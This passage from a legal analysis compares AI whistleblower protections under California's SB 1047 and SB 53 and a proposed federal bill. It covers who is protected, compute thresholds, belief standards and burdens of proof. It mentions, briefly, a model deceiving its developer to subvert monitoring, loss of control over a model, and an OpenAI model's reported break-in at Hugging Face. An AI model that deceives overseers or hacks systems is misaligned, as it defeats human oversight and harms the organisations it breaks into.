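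Obernolte and Trahan released the House draft to collect comments before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Many observers doubted that it would get out of committee, according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Sayidali and colleagues still described it as a draft in August.

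On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a separate AI safety bill as early as the following week. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a sponsor of Grassley's bill, were discussing the proposal. Rozen reported that it would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

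Rozen doesn't mention whistleblower protections, but a federal duty of care would have affected them. Under either S. 1792 or the House draft, an employee who thought a company was releasing a model without reasonable precautions could then have reported a violation of federal law, without relying on a clause about lawful dangers. President Trump suggested on September 14 that existing powers were adequate, which made his signature unlikely, and by the end of the month Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled.

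## Which workers and which companies are covered?

Even a warning about a danger that meets every legal test is protected only if the law covers both the worker and the company. For warnings about dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only employees in certain safety roles at companies that have trained or begun to train a very large model. SB 1047 would have protected more kinds of workers at a similar set of companies. The federal bill would protect employees and contractors of almost any business, whether or not it develops AI.

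### Who counts as a "covered employee"

Section 1107 of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 53 lists four kinds of incident but doesn't name any jobs, so employees have to work out whether their own job qualifies. The jobs in this table are only examples.

| Critical safety incident | Employees who might be responsible for the risk |
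|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, which causes death, injury or property damage | Security engineers who control access to the weights |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Evaluators who test whether a model helps with weapons; engineers who build safeguards |
| The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | Staff who design test environments or monitor AI agents |
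| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Researchers who study deception; staff who review models' reasoning |

The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad and a narrow reading of the definition of covered employees. On the broad reading, any employee with some responsibility for information security could qualify, since protecting the company's data helps prevent the theft of model weights. On the narrow reading, only the safety team would qualify, or only those of its members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute expects the definition to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but says the question may end up in court.

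The narrowest reading does not fit the wording well. Theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it causes any property damage, and loss of control of a model is one if it injures a single person. An employee who works to prevent such events is addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, even if the job has nothing to do with disasters that could kill more than 50 people.

The word "responsible" has to mean more than locking a laptop and reporting suspicious emails, because nearly everyone at an AI company is supposed to do those things. A judge would probably look at what the company had assigned the employee to do. A security engineer who controls access to model weights should qualify, while one who maintains the office wireless network probably wouldn't.

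A company could therefore affect its employees' protection by changing their duties. Suppose an evaluator notices a danger in March, moves to a marketing team in April as part of a routine reorganization, and reports the danger in May. The definition is in the present tense, so the company could argue that the evaluator was no longer a covered employee by then.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights. A company can send each covered employee a written notice every year, which gives recipients good evidence that they are covered. It can instead post a notice in the workplace, but then readers have to guess whether it applies to them.

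The definition also limits who may receive an internal report. A covered employee can go to a person with authority over them, or to another *covered employee* with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If an evaluator warned the head of communications, who is neither, the evaluator could lose protection, so telling their own manager is safer.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, so an evaluator in the London office of a San Francisco company may have no protection under SB 53.

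### How SB 53 came to exclude contractors

The final text of California's SB 1047 protected employees in any job and expressly included corporate officers. It also counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from the large models the bill regulated.

SB 53 uses most of that phrase to determine which employees qualify, whereas SB 1047 used it to determine which outsiders did. Outsiders no longer qualify under SB 53.

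Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators removed most of these groups in early September 2025, in amendments that also narrowed the dangers a person could report. The newspaper says contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the change may have excluded more people than the bill still protected.

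Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI feared that wider coverage would bring more abuse. Gandhi told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. The sponsors also wanted to assure the companies that whistleblowers wouldn't drag them into disputes "in public or in private".

In June, Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits", the Public Press reports. Wiener maintained that he had based SB 53 on the group's recommendations, but the enacted text contradicts this one.

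Excluding people by job is a poor way to address Gandhi's reasonable worry about abuse. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to competitors or the press, whoever makes them, and section 1102.5 already lets every employee report a legal violation to the government. That section protects a product engineer who reports that the company published a required safety document two days late. But SB 53 probably doesn't protect the same engineer for reporting that a model could help someone kill thousands of people, if the company has broken no law.

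A better argument for the limit is that safety staff understand the risks best, so their reports will be better informed. The Institute for Law & AI counts this as an advantage of the definition. But the argument is weakened by the fact that other workers can also discover dangers. An engineer who studies how customers use a model may be the first to see them getting around its safeguards, and a contractor hired to attack the model may know more about its weaknesses than most of the company's employees.

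### Five people who report the same danger

Suppose a San Francisco company regulated by SB 53 has a large model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The company has broken no law, and the danger is serious enough to qualify under all three texts. Five people learn about the danger and report it to a suitable government official.

| Who reports | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
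| A safety evaluator at the company | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A product engineer at the company | Protected | Probably not protected | Protected |
| A contract red-teamer, paid to attack the model and find its weaknesses | Protected | Not protected, unless legally an employee | Protected |
| An employee of an outside testing organization | Probably protected if the organization is a contractor | Not protected | Protected against the testing organization, but probably not against the AI company |
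| Someone who has resigned from the company's safety team | Unclear | Unclear | Protected |

The product engineer might tell a colleague on the safety team, who could then make the report. But SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer for doing that, and section 1102.5 doesn't either, because nobody has broken a law. SB 53 requires only the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and only for covered employees. The engineer would have a better claim to coverage if the job included maintaining the filters that block questions about weapons, because that work addresses a catastrophic risk.

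The red-teamer might be able to claim protection under SB 53 as an employee. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are really employees. This is easier to argue in California than in most states, because California's Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing AI models is arguably part of an AI company's usual business. But the law has many exceptions, and a freelancer who tests models for several companies would have a weaker case. The red-teamer would have to win this argument in court before the court considered the warning.

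The U.S. Senate bill explicitly covers independent contractors. It would forbid employers to discriminate against them in the terms of their work, so a company couldn't cut a contract red-teamer's pay or end the contract as punishment for making a report.

The federal bill also names former employees and former contractors, and it forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment". Many people wait until they have left a company to criticize it, and the company can still retaliate by blacklisting them or withholding money. The two California texts don't mention former employees. Someone who reported a danger while working at a company that SB 53 covers, and then resigned, could argue that the protection began when they made the report. Someone who resigned before reporting would have to persuade a court that "employee" includes former employees.

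None of the texts expressly protects a whistleblower's family. The Institute for Law & AI points out that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI and that the European Union's whistleblower directive covers family members. An employee willing to risk their own job may still stay silent to protect their partner's job.

### Why outside testers are the hardest case

Outside testers can learn a lot about a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

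Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organizations, giving them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. An embedded evaluator at a company that SB 53 covers could read the same test results as a covered employee but have none of the employee's protection.

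SB 1047 protected outsiders better. It barred developers and their contractors and subcontractors from retaliating against employees. It also required developers to open the anonymous internal channel to contractors' employees who worked on the large models. A testing organization working without a contract might have fallen outside these rules, although its staff could have argued that they were unpaid advisers.

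Gitau and colleagues object that the federal bill leaves out researchers whose organization tests a company's model through a partnership. These researchers aren't employees or contractors of the AI company, so they wouldn't be covered individuals in relation to it. The bill would still protect them from retaliation by their own employer, because a testing organization is an employer too and the bill doesn't require the reported danger to come from the employer's own work. The organization therefore couldn't fire a researcher for telling Congress about a danger from an AI company's model, even if it feared losing access to that company's systems.

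But the AI company could refuse to let the researcher test its models again. The researcher might argue that the company had retaliated "indirectly", a word the bill uses. The company would probably win, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, and the company had never paid the researcher.

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They also want "employer" to include any entity that can influence that person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays them. Congress has fixed similar problems before. In 2013, for example, it protected the employees of federal contractors, who don't work for the government directly.

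Their other precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower provision covers fraud at public companies. The Department of Labor read the provision so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Grassley, who helped write the provision, objected, and in 2010 Congress extended it to subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

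*Lawson* only partly supports the proposal, because the workers in that case were suing their own employers, while an outside tester most needs protection against a company that doesn't employ them. Extending the law to cover such companies could also reduce outside testing, which AI companies often allow voluntarily. A company might agree to fewer partnerships if it couldn't easily end one after a tester reported it.

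That drawback is smaller where a law requires outside testing. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires the major developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. A version of AB 1405 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in 2025 included a whistleblower clause, but it protected an auditor's employees only for reporting that the *auditor* had broken the bill's rules. It would not have protected an employee who reported that a model was dangerous but lawful.

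### The 10^26 threshold in SB 53

SB 53's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law applies only at frontier developers, the companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI identified only two companies publicly known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI.

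Other companies may have crossed the threshold without saying so, because developers usually keep these figures secret from competitors. This is a problem for employees because SB 53 protects a covered employee who is reasonably mistaken about a danger, but not someone who is reasonably mistaken about whether their employer is a frontier developer. If an evaluator reasonably but wrongly believes that their company has trained a large enough model, section 1107.1 doesn't apply. A company that has published the safety framework SB 53 requires would have some trouble denying that it is a frontier developer, although it could say that it published the framework voluntarily.

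In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

Anthropic's employees may still be protected despite this statement. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and "most" leaves room for several such models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. If either of them did, Anthropic's covered employees can report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, including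 the smaller ones.

The disclosure shows that a company could build one of the world's most capable models without becoming a frontier developer. A new company that trained only models as efficient as these would have no duties to its safety staff under section 1107.1. The staff couldn't rely much on section 1102.5 either, because SB 53's transparency rules wouldn't apply to their employer, so they would have fewer violations to report.

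Some of SB 53's rules don't apply to a frontier developer's models that fall below the threshold. For example, the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, so an employee can't report the lack of one as a violation. Employees who work on these smaller models may therefore depend more on the protection for disclosing dangers that break no law.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they relied only on the 10^26 FLOP training-compute threshold (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, a Chinese news report). Wiener has called SB 53's failure to cover the break-in a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

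OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to the state, perhaps because of the computing threshold or because the definition of a critical safety incident usually requires actual harm. In either case, the whistleblower provisions still apply to OpenAI's safety staff, because OpenAI is a frontier developer regardless of the model's size. Its covered employees could have warned about the model if they had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

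### Would a lower threshold help?

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects AI to speed up research on algorithms, so models may keep improving quickly even if training runs don't grow much. In that case, a fixed threshold will miss more capable models every year.

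SB 1047 would have dealt with part of this problem. Its whistleblower clause also applied only to companies that had trained a large model, but a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027. The minimum training cost of $100 million would have stayed, so a company that trained a powerful model for less than that might still not have been covered. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

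On December 7, 2026, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would revise SB 53 and place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers. The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on it (Mowshowitz, 2026). The summary in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) says that AB 1 "strengthens whistleblower protections" but doesn't explain how. A lower threshold alone would cover more companies but would not extend coverage to contractors, product engineers or the new embedded evaluators.

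The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would burden small companies. In October, the investor David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill that used 10^25, warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The objection is serious for audits and safety frameworks, which cost money even when nothing goes wrong, but weak for whistleblower protections, because a startup can comply with a ban on retaliation by not retaliating. California could apply that ban to every AI developer and keep the costlier duties for the largest.

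### Almost any employer under the federal bill

The U.S. Senate bill has no computing threshold and no minimum revenue or number of employees. It defines an employer as any person or organization that engages in commerce, or in an activity affecting commerce, and pays someone for work. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the bill with SB 53, notes that it isn't limited to AI companies.

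The bill would therefore protect people who see what happens after a company releases a model. An engineer at a power company, for example, could report that an AI agent has unsafe access to the grid. SB 53 wouldn't protect that engineer, who doesn't work for a frontier developer. The bill would also protect the staff of a small startup that adapted someone else's model for use in a biology laboratory. They wouldn't need to know how much computing power went into training the model.

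A volunteer who tests models has no employer under the federal bill, which requires that workers be paid, whereas SB 1047 would have protected an unpaid adviser who worked on the risk of critical harm. The federal bill also doesn't mention work done abroad, and courts usually presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. An evaluator in an American company's London office would therefore probably have no more protection under the federal bill than under SB 53.

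## How sure must the person reporting be?

Few employees can be certain that a model is dangerous before it has hurt anyone. Each of the three texts requires the employee to hold a particular belief and, for most reports, to have good grounds for it, but none requires certainty. An employee who sues for retaliation must also prove some facts, but never has to prove that the danger was real.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal bill |
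|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the government | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Report to a manager | No explicit ban on retaliation | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Anonymous report inside the company | Good faith | Good faith | No such channel |
| Burdens of proof in a retaliation case | Not stated | Stated | Stated for Labor Department complaints, but not for lawsuits |

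### Honest belief and good grounds

Good faith, or honest belief, is a subjective standard, while "reasonable cause to believe" is an objective one. In *Veto v. The Boeing Company* (2026), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit applied both standards to a worker's complaints about the smell of marijuana. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, requires reasonable cause. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects "bona fide" complaints about unsafe working conditions, which the court took to mean complaints made in good faith.

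Christopher Veto had complained eight times in writing to security staff and about six times in person to a manager. Investigators smelled no marijuana, found no paraphernalia and saw nobody impaired. Fourteen people who worked near the colleague Veto suspected gave no sign of sharing his suspicion. The court ruled that no reasonable jury could find that he had reasonable cause. It also rejected the good-faith claim, because Veto's complaints were mainly about moving to another desk or working remotely and expressed no concern about safety.

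Judges should rarely decide whether a belief was reasonable, because that question normally goes to a jury unless there is no room for reasonable disagreement. The Ninth Circuit contrasted Veto's case with an earlier one that was for a jury to decide because other members of the whistleblower's team may have shared the belief. An AI evaluator whose colleagues are alarmed by the same test results should therefore have a good chance of reaching a jury. An evaluator who worries alone, after the company has investigated several times and found nothing, is closer to Veto's position. But a small chance of a disaster is harder to check for than marijuana, so a court should give a company's reassurance about its model less weight.

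A whistleblower's belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. Manuel Contreras thought that a California company, Green Thumb Produce, was violating the state's Equal Pay Act by paying coworkers more for similar work. The act forbids only pay differences based on gender, race or ethnicity, which were not involved. A jury nevertheless awarded Contreras more than $182,000, according to the National Law Review. Plaintiff Magazine (2026) reports that the trial judge overturned the whistleblower part of the verdict because Contreras had misunderstood the act, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2025. The court explained that employees can't rely on a law that doesn't exist, but that Contreras had "some legal foundation" for the suspicion and didn't have to prove an actual violation (quoted in Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*).

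Contreras had a tenth-grade education, and a court might expect more of a specialist. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends comparing whistleblowers with a reasonable person of similar expertise in the same circumstances. Misreading a biology test may be a reasonable mistake for a security engineer but not for the biologist who designed the test. Expertise can therefore count against whistleblowers as well as for them. This matters under SB 53, which protects employees who report lawful dangers only if they are responsible for handling safety risks.

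The employee must also actually hold the belief. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2025), the model jury instruction for section 1102.5, cites a 2019 decision that employees don't have to name the law they think the employer broke. But they must reasonably believe that their information reveals something unlawful. James Carter, the coach who reported the creatine shakes, lost partly because he hadn't thought anyone was breaking the law.

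But the instruction also tells jurors to ignore the employee's motive and consider only the content of the report. That advice comes from a 2012 decision, five years after Carter's case. So an evaluator who reports a violation mainly because they fear what the model could do is in a stronger position than Carter was, provided they also believe the company broke a law. A grudge against a manager shouldn't matter either. Under SB 53's protection for reporting dangers, the evaluator only has to believe the danger exists.

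All these California decisions concern section 1102.5. SB 53 uses the same phrase, "reasonable cause to believe", and courts will probably give it the same meaning.

The U.S. Senate bill is slightly broader. It protects information about an AI violation, *or* about conduct that the person reasonably believes is one. Read literally, this means that a correct report is protected even if the employee had no good grounds for it. An employee who guessed right could therefore have a claim under the federal bill, but probably not under SB 53, where protection depends on the employee's reasons.

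### Good-faith reports without reasonable cause

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger. But the law's ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punishes them.

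Suppose a junior evaluator with little training in chemistry notices that a model gives unusually fluent answers about nerve agents, and uses the channel to ask for an expert check. The evaluator is honestly worried but may not know enough to have reasonable cause. A company should want reports like this, because it can check them quickly and may catch something important. Yet SB 53 doesn't clearly stop the company from firing the evaluator for making one.

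Anonymity would offer limited protection. The institute expects that companies can often identify who wrote an internal report, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid them to try. The institute overstates the law when it writes in the same analysis that SB 53 "clearly prohibits retaliation" against people qualified to use the channel, as its own example of the good-faith report shows.

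The junior evaluator might still have a legal argument. SB 53 requires the internal process to be "reasonable", and a court could decide that a process isn't reasonable if the company fires people for using it. Section 6310 might help if the model also endangered the company's own staff. But an employee shouldn't have to rely on either argument.

The legislature could solve the problem by forbidding retaliation against anyone who uses the channel in good faith. This would protect sincere employees with baseless fears. Companies could object to that, but a company usually loses only the time needed to check a baseless internal report. Since 2007, federal law has protected railroad workers' good-faith reports of hazards without requiring reasonable cause.

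The federal bill avoids this mismatch by setting the same standard for reports to managers and to the government. But it doesn't require companies to provide an anonymous channel, and it would protect the junior evaluator's report only if the worry was reasonable or turned out to be correct.

### Does the belief have to extend to SB 53's numbers?

An employee who reports a lawful danger needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets every part of the definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

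The report itself probably doesn't have to include an estimate of how many people would die. Employees can use section 1102.5 without naming a law, so it would be odd to deny SB 53's protection to someone who described a model's help with a contagious pathogen but didn't give an estimate.

An employee who misunderstands the threshold is in a weaker position. Suppose an evaluator thinks that SB 53 covers any risk of more than ten deaths and reports a danger to 20 people. Contreras won despite misreading the law he accused his employer of breaking, but a court could treat the evaluator's mistake differently because it concerns what the whistleblower law protects. SB 53 also requires companies to notify covered employees of their rights, and a clear notice would make the mistake harder to excuse.

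The threshold applies to the size of the possible disaster, not to the average number of deaths. Two evaluators might each report that a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack. One estimates a 2 percent chance that an attack will kill 2,000 people and otherwise expects no deaths, which gives an average of 40 deaths (0.02 × 2,000). The other is almost certain that an attack will kill 30 people and seriously injure nobody else.

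Both averages are below 50, but SB 53 could protect only the evaluator who fears 2,000 deaths, not the one who expects 30. The table adds two variations.

| Evaluator's estimate | Average deaths | Chance of more than 50 deaths | Could it be a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of 2,000 deaths | 40 | 2% | Yes, if the risk is "material" |
| 1% chance of 2,000 deaths | 20 | 1% | Yes, if the risk is "material" |
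| Almost certainly 30 deaths | About 30 | Practically none | No |
| 90% chance of 30 deaths, 10% chance of 60 | 33 | 10% | Yes, if the risk is "material" |

A 1 percent chance of 2,000 deaths could qualify even though it would cause fewer deaths on average than a near-certainty of 30 deaths. SB 53 doesn't say how likely a disaster must be before the risk is material. A judge could reasonably treat a 2 percent chance of 2,000 deaths as material because so many people would die. But the danger also has to be "specific and substantial", and a judge who borrowed the Federal Circuit's test from the *Chambers* case could count the low probability against the evaluator.

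The federal bill might produce the opposite results. A danger that was almost certain to kill 30 people would be a strong example of a substantial and specific danger, provided someone had failed to respond to it appropriately. The 2 percent risk would be much easier to challenge as improbable. Two evaluators at the same company could therefore each have a good claim under one law and a weak claim under the other.

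SB 1047's wording could have covered both warnings. Its test of "unreasonable risk" would probably have let a court weigh a disaster's likelihood against its severity, and a chemical attack that killed 30 people might have counted as "mass casualties".

SB 53's threshold may exclude fewer warnings than the example suggests, because evaluators rarely have grounds for an estimate as exact as 30 deaths. Someone whose best guess is 30 may also have good reason to think the number could exceed 50, as in the table's last row. Serious injuries count too, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 21 others would be large enough. The threshold is most likely to exclude a warning when something limits the number of possible victims, such as the size of the building where an attack could happen.

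### Would an employee need a crystal ball?

Under SB 53, employees only have to identify a risk. Tracy Rosenberg's "crystal ball" objection to SB 53, made to the San Francisco Public Press, would be right if they had to predict that a disaster would happen. The evaluator who estimates a 2 percent chance of disaster thinks it probably won't happen. If 50 evaluators each reported a separate 2 percent risk and all their estimates were right, the expected number of disasters would be one. A company therefore couldn't show that a warning was unreasonable merely by pointing out that nothing had happened since.

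The employee doesn't have to be right about the risk either. Suppose the evaluator relied on careful tests, but later experiments showed that the model's instructions for making the weapon didn't work. SB 53 would still protect the original report if the evaluator had reasonable cause when making it. Contreras's case supports this reading, since the court granted protection despite a mistake that a lawyer could have corrected in a few minutes.

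Rosenberg's objection is more persuasive as a complaint about the threshold. Two competent evaluators might look at the same data and honestly predict different numbers of deaths, say 40 and 60. If the one who predicts 40 thinks more than 50 deaths is practically impossible, the company can argue that this person never believed there was a catastrophic risk. The one who predicts 60 would have a better claim, even though neither estimate was unreasonable.

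The cautious evaluator could reply that SB 53 requires only reasonable *cause* to believe, and that the data provided it. That reply is risky because California courts applying section 1102.5 also expect the employee to hold the belief. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number, which is usually a more honest description of such a risk.

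The Institute for Law & AI considers "reasonable cause to believe" favorable to whistleblowers. Loosening the standard to good faith would do little to help employees with the threshold, because they would still have to decide whether they honestly expected 40 deaths or 60. Lowering or removing the threshold would help them directly.

### What the employee has to prove in court

In a section 1102.5 case, the employee must prove that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. In the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, those parts include the report, the reasonable cause behind it, the employer's action against the employee, and a link between the report and that action. Under SB 53, jurors could similarly rule for the evaluator who feared 2,000 deaths if they found it more likely than not that the evaluator had reasonable cause to believe there was a material risk.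 They would not have to think the attack itself was more likely than not.

The link between the report and the punishment is often the hardest thing to prove, because an employer can usually offer another explanation. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that retaliation was a "contributing factor" in the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons (Labor Code section 1107.1(g), reproduced by FindLaw).

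California's legislature copied this wording almost exactly from section 1102.6, which governs cases under the general whistleblower law. Justice Kruger (2022) explained how that section works in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, a unanimous California Supreme Court decision. Wallen Lawson, who stocked PPG's paint in Lowe's stores, said a supervisor had ordered him to mix slow-selling paint in shades that customers hadn't requested. Lowe's would then have had to sell it cheaply, and PPG could have avoided buying it back. Lawson complained twice to an anonymous ethics hotline and told the supervisor he wouldn't take part. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left Lawson working for the same supervisor, who later recommended firing him for poor performance.

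A federal judge dismissed Lawson's whistleblower claim because he couldn't show that PPG's complaint about his performance was a pretext. Justice Kruger held that he didn't need to show this. An employee meets the initial burden by showing that retaliation was one of the reasons for the firing, even if the employer also had a genuine reason. The employer can then win only by meeting its own burden.

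Suppose an AI evaluator misses two deadlines, reports a catastrophic risk, and is fired a week later. The evaluator can admit that the company was unhappy about the deadlines and still show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove that it would have fired the evaluator for the missed deadlines alone. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense*, the matching instruction for employers, requires proof that the company would have fired the employee anyway "at that time". That would be difficult to prove if the company had kept other evaluators who missed similar deadlines.

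Reporting risks is part of an evaluator's job, and Ganz and Koch warn that companies may argue that evaluators who do so are only doing their normal work, not whistleblowing. California's jury instruction rejects that argument for section 1102.5. SB 53 doesn't address it, but a court should reject it there too, since the protection for reporting dangers would mean little if it excluded reports that safety staff make as part of their work.

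Ganz and Koch also recommend presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, an idea they take from another California law, SB 497. Section 1107.1 doesn't contain that presumption. The evaluator could still use how soon the dismissal followed the report as evidence, but would have to persuade the jury that the report led to the dismissal.

Section 22607 of California's *SB 1047* set no burdens of proof. *Lawson* recounts that section 1102.5 had none either until 2003, so courts borrowed a test that required employees to show that their employer's stated reason was a pretext. Courts could have applied the same test to SB 1047, which would have made a claim about a lawful danger harder to prove than one about a violation.

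### The federal burdens of proof

For complaints to the Department of Labor, the federal bill adopts the burdens of proof in section 42121(b) of Title 49, a law that protects airline workers, and these are almost the same as SB 53's. The employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

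The bill is less clear about lawsuits. Employees may sue in federal court if the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, but the paragraph on court cases covers only jury trials and deadlines. A company could argue that the airline law's burdens don't apply in court and that the employee has to meet a stricter test of causation. A judge might well reject this, since it would be strange for the burden to become heavier just because the department was slow. Congress could prevent the argument by adding a sentence that applies the airline law's burdens to lawsuits, as the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does.

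The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted those burdens in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant reports that he had to certify as independent. UBS fired him soon afterward. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he hadn't been required to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court, holding that a whistleblower doesn't need to show the employer acted out of hostility.

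The federal AI bill forbids discrimination "because of" a report in wording close to Sarbanes-Oxley's, so the same rule would probably apply. Under that rule, a manager who fired an evaluator for warnings that were delaying a launch couldn't escape liability by showing that he bore the evaluator no ill will.

The California court wrote in *Lawson* that section 1102.6 requires retaliatory intent, which seems to conflict with *Murray*. The difference may be mostly one of wording. The justices in *Murray* rejected a requirement of something like animus, while *Lawson* lets an employee win by showing that at least one of the employer's reasons was retaliatory. Under either approach, the calm manager fired the evaluator for making a report. But a company defending a claim under SB 53 could cite that sentence from *Lawson*, and the employee would have to explain why it doesn't require ill will.

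Courts also disagree about what makes something a contributing factor. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit overturned the $903,300 verdict for a second time, with one judge dissenting. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. The majority said the factor must actually have caused the dismissal or helped to cause it. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before firing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing has affected how the company proceeds, but it may have played no part in the decision to fire.

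Murray cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that had used the broader description, though the Second Circuit noted that none of them had considered whether it was suitable for a jury. On November 24, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to settle the question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). If Congress passed the federal bill, an AI employee suing in New York could therefore face a stricter test than one suing in California. California's jury instruction for section 1102.5 uses the broader description, which should help employees who sue under SB 53.

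Murray lost his job in early 2012, and 13 years later the courts were still arguing over the wording of a jury instruction. SB 53 lets covered employees get help sooner by asking a court for a temporary order against the company. An employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, but doesn't have to prove the whole case first. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and the order stays in force while the company appeals.

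## Do nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law still restrict a warning about a lawful danger?

Even if a company can't legally fire an employee for a warning, it may still be able to sue them for it. AI companies commonly have staff sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), and trade secret law separately protects much of what they know. SB 1047, SB 53 and the federal bill all limit how a company can use an NDA, but only for the reports they protect, so the definition of a reportable danger also determines when a company can enforce an NDA. None of the three gives whistleblowers immunity from trade secret claims.

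### Which promises lose their force

California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to block protected reports to the two state officials who could receive them, "including through terms and conditions of employment", or to try to enforce such terms. Because "including" makes employment terms only one example, a company probably couldn't have avoided the ban by putting a promise not to make such reports in a separate exit agreement.

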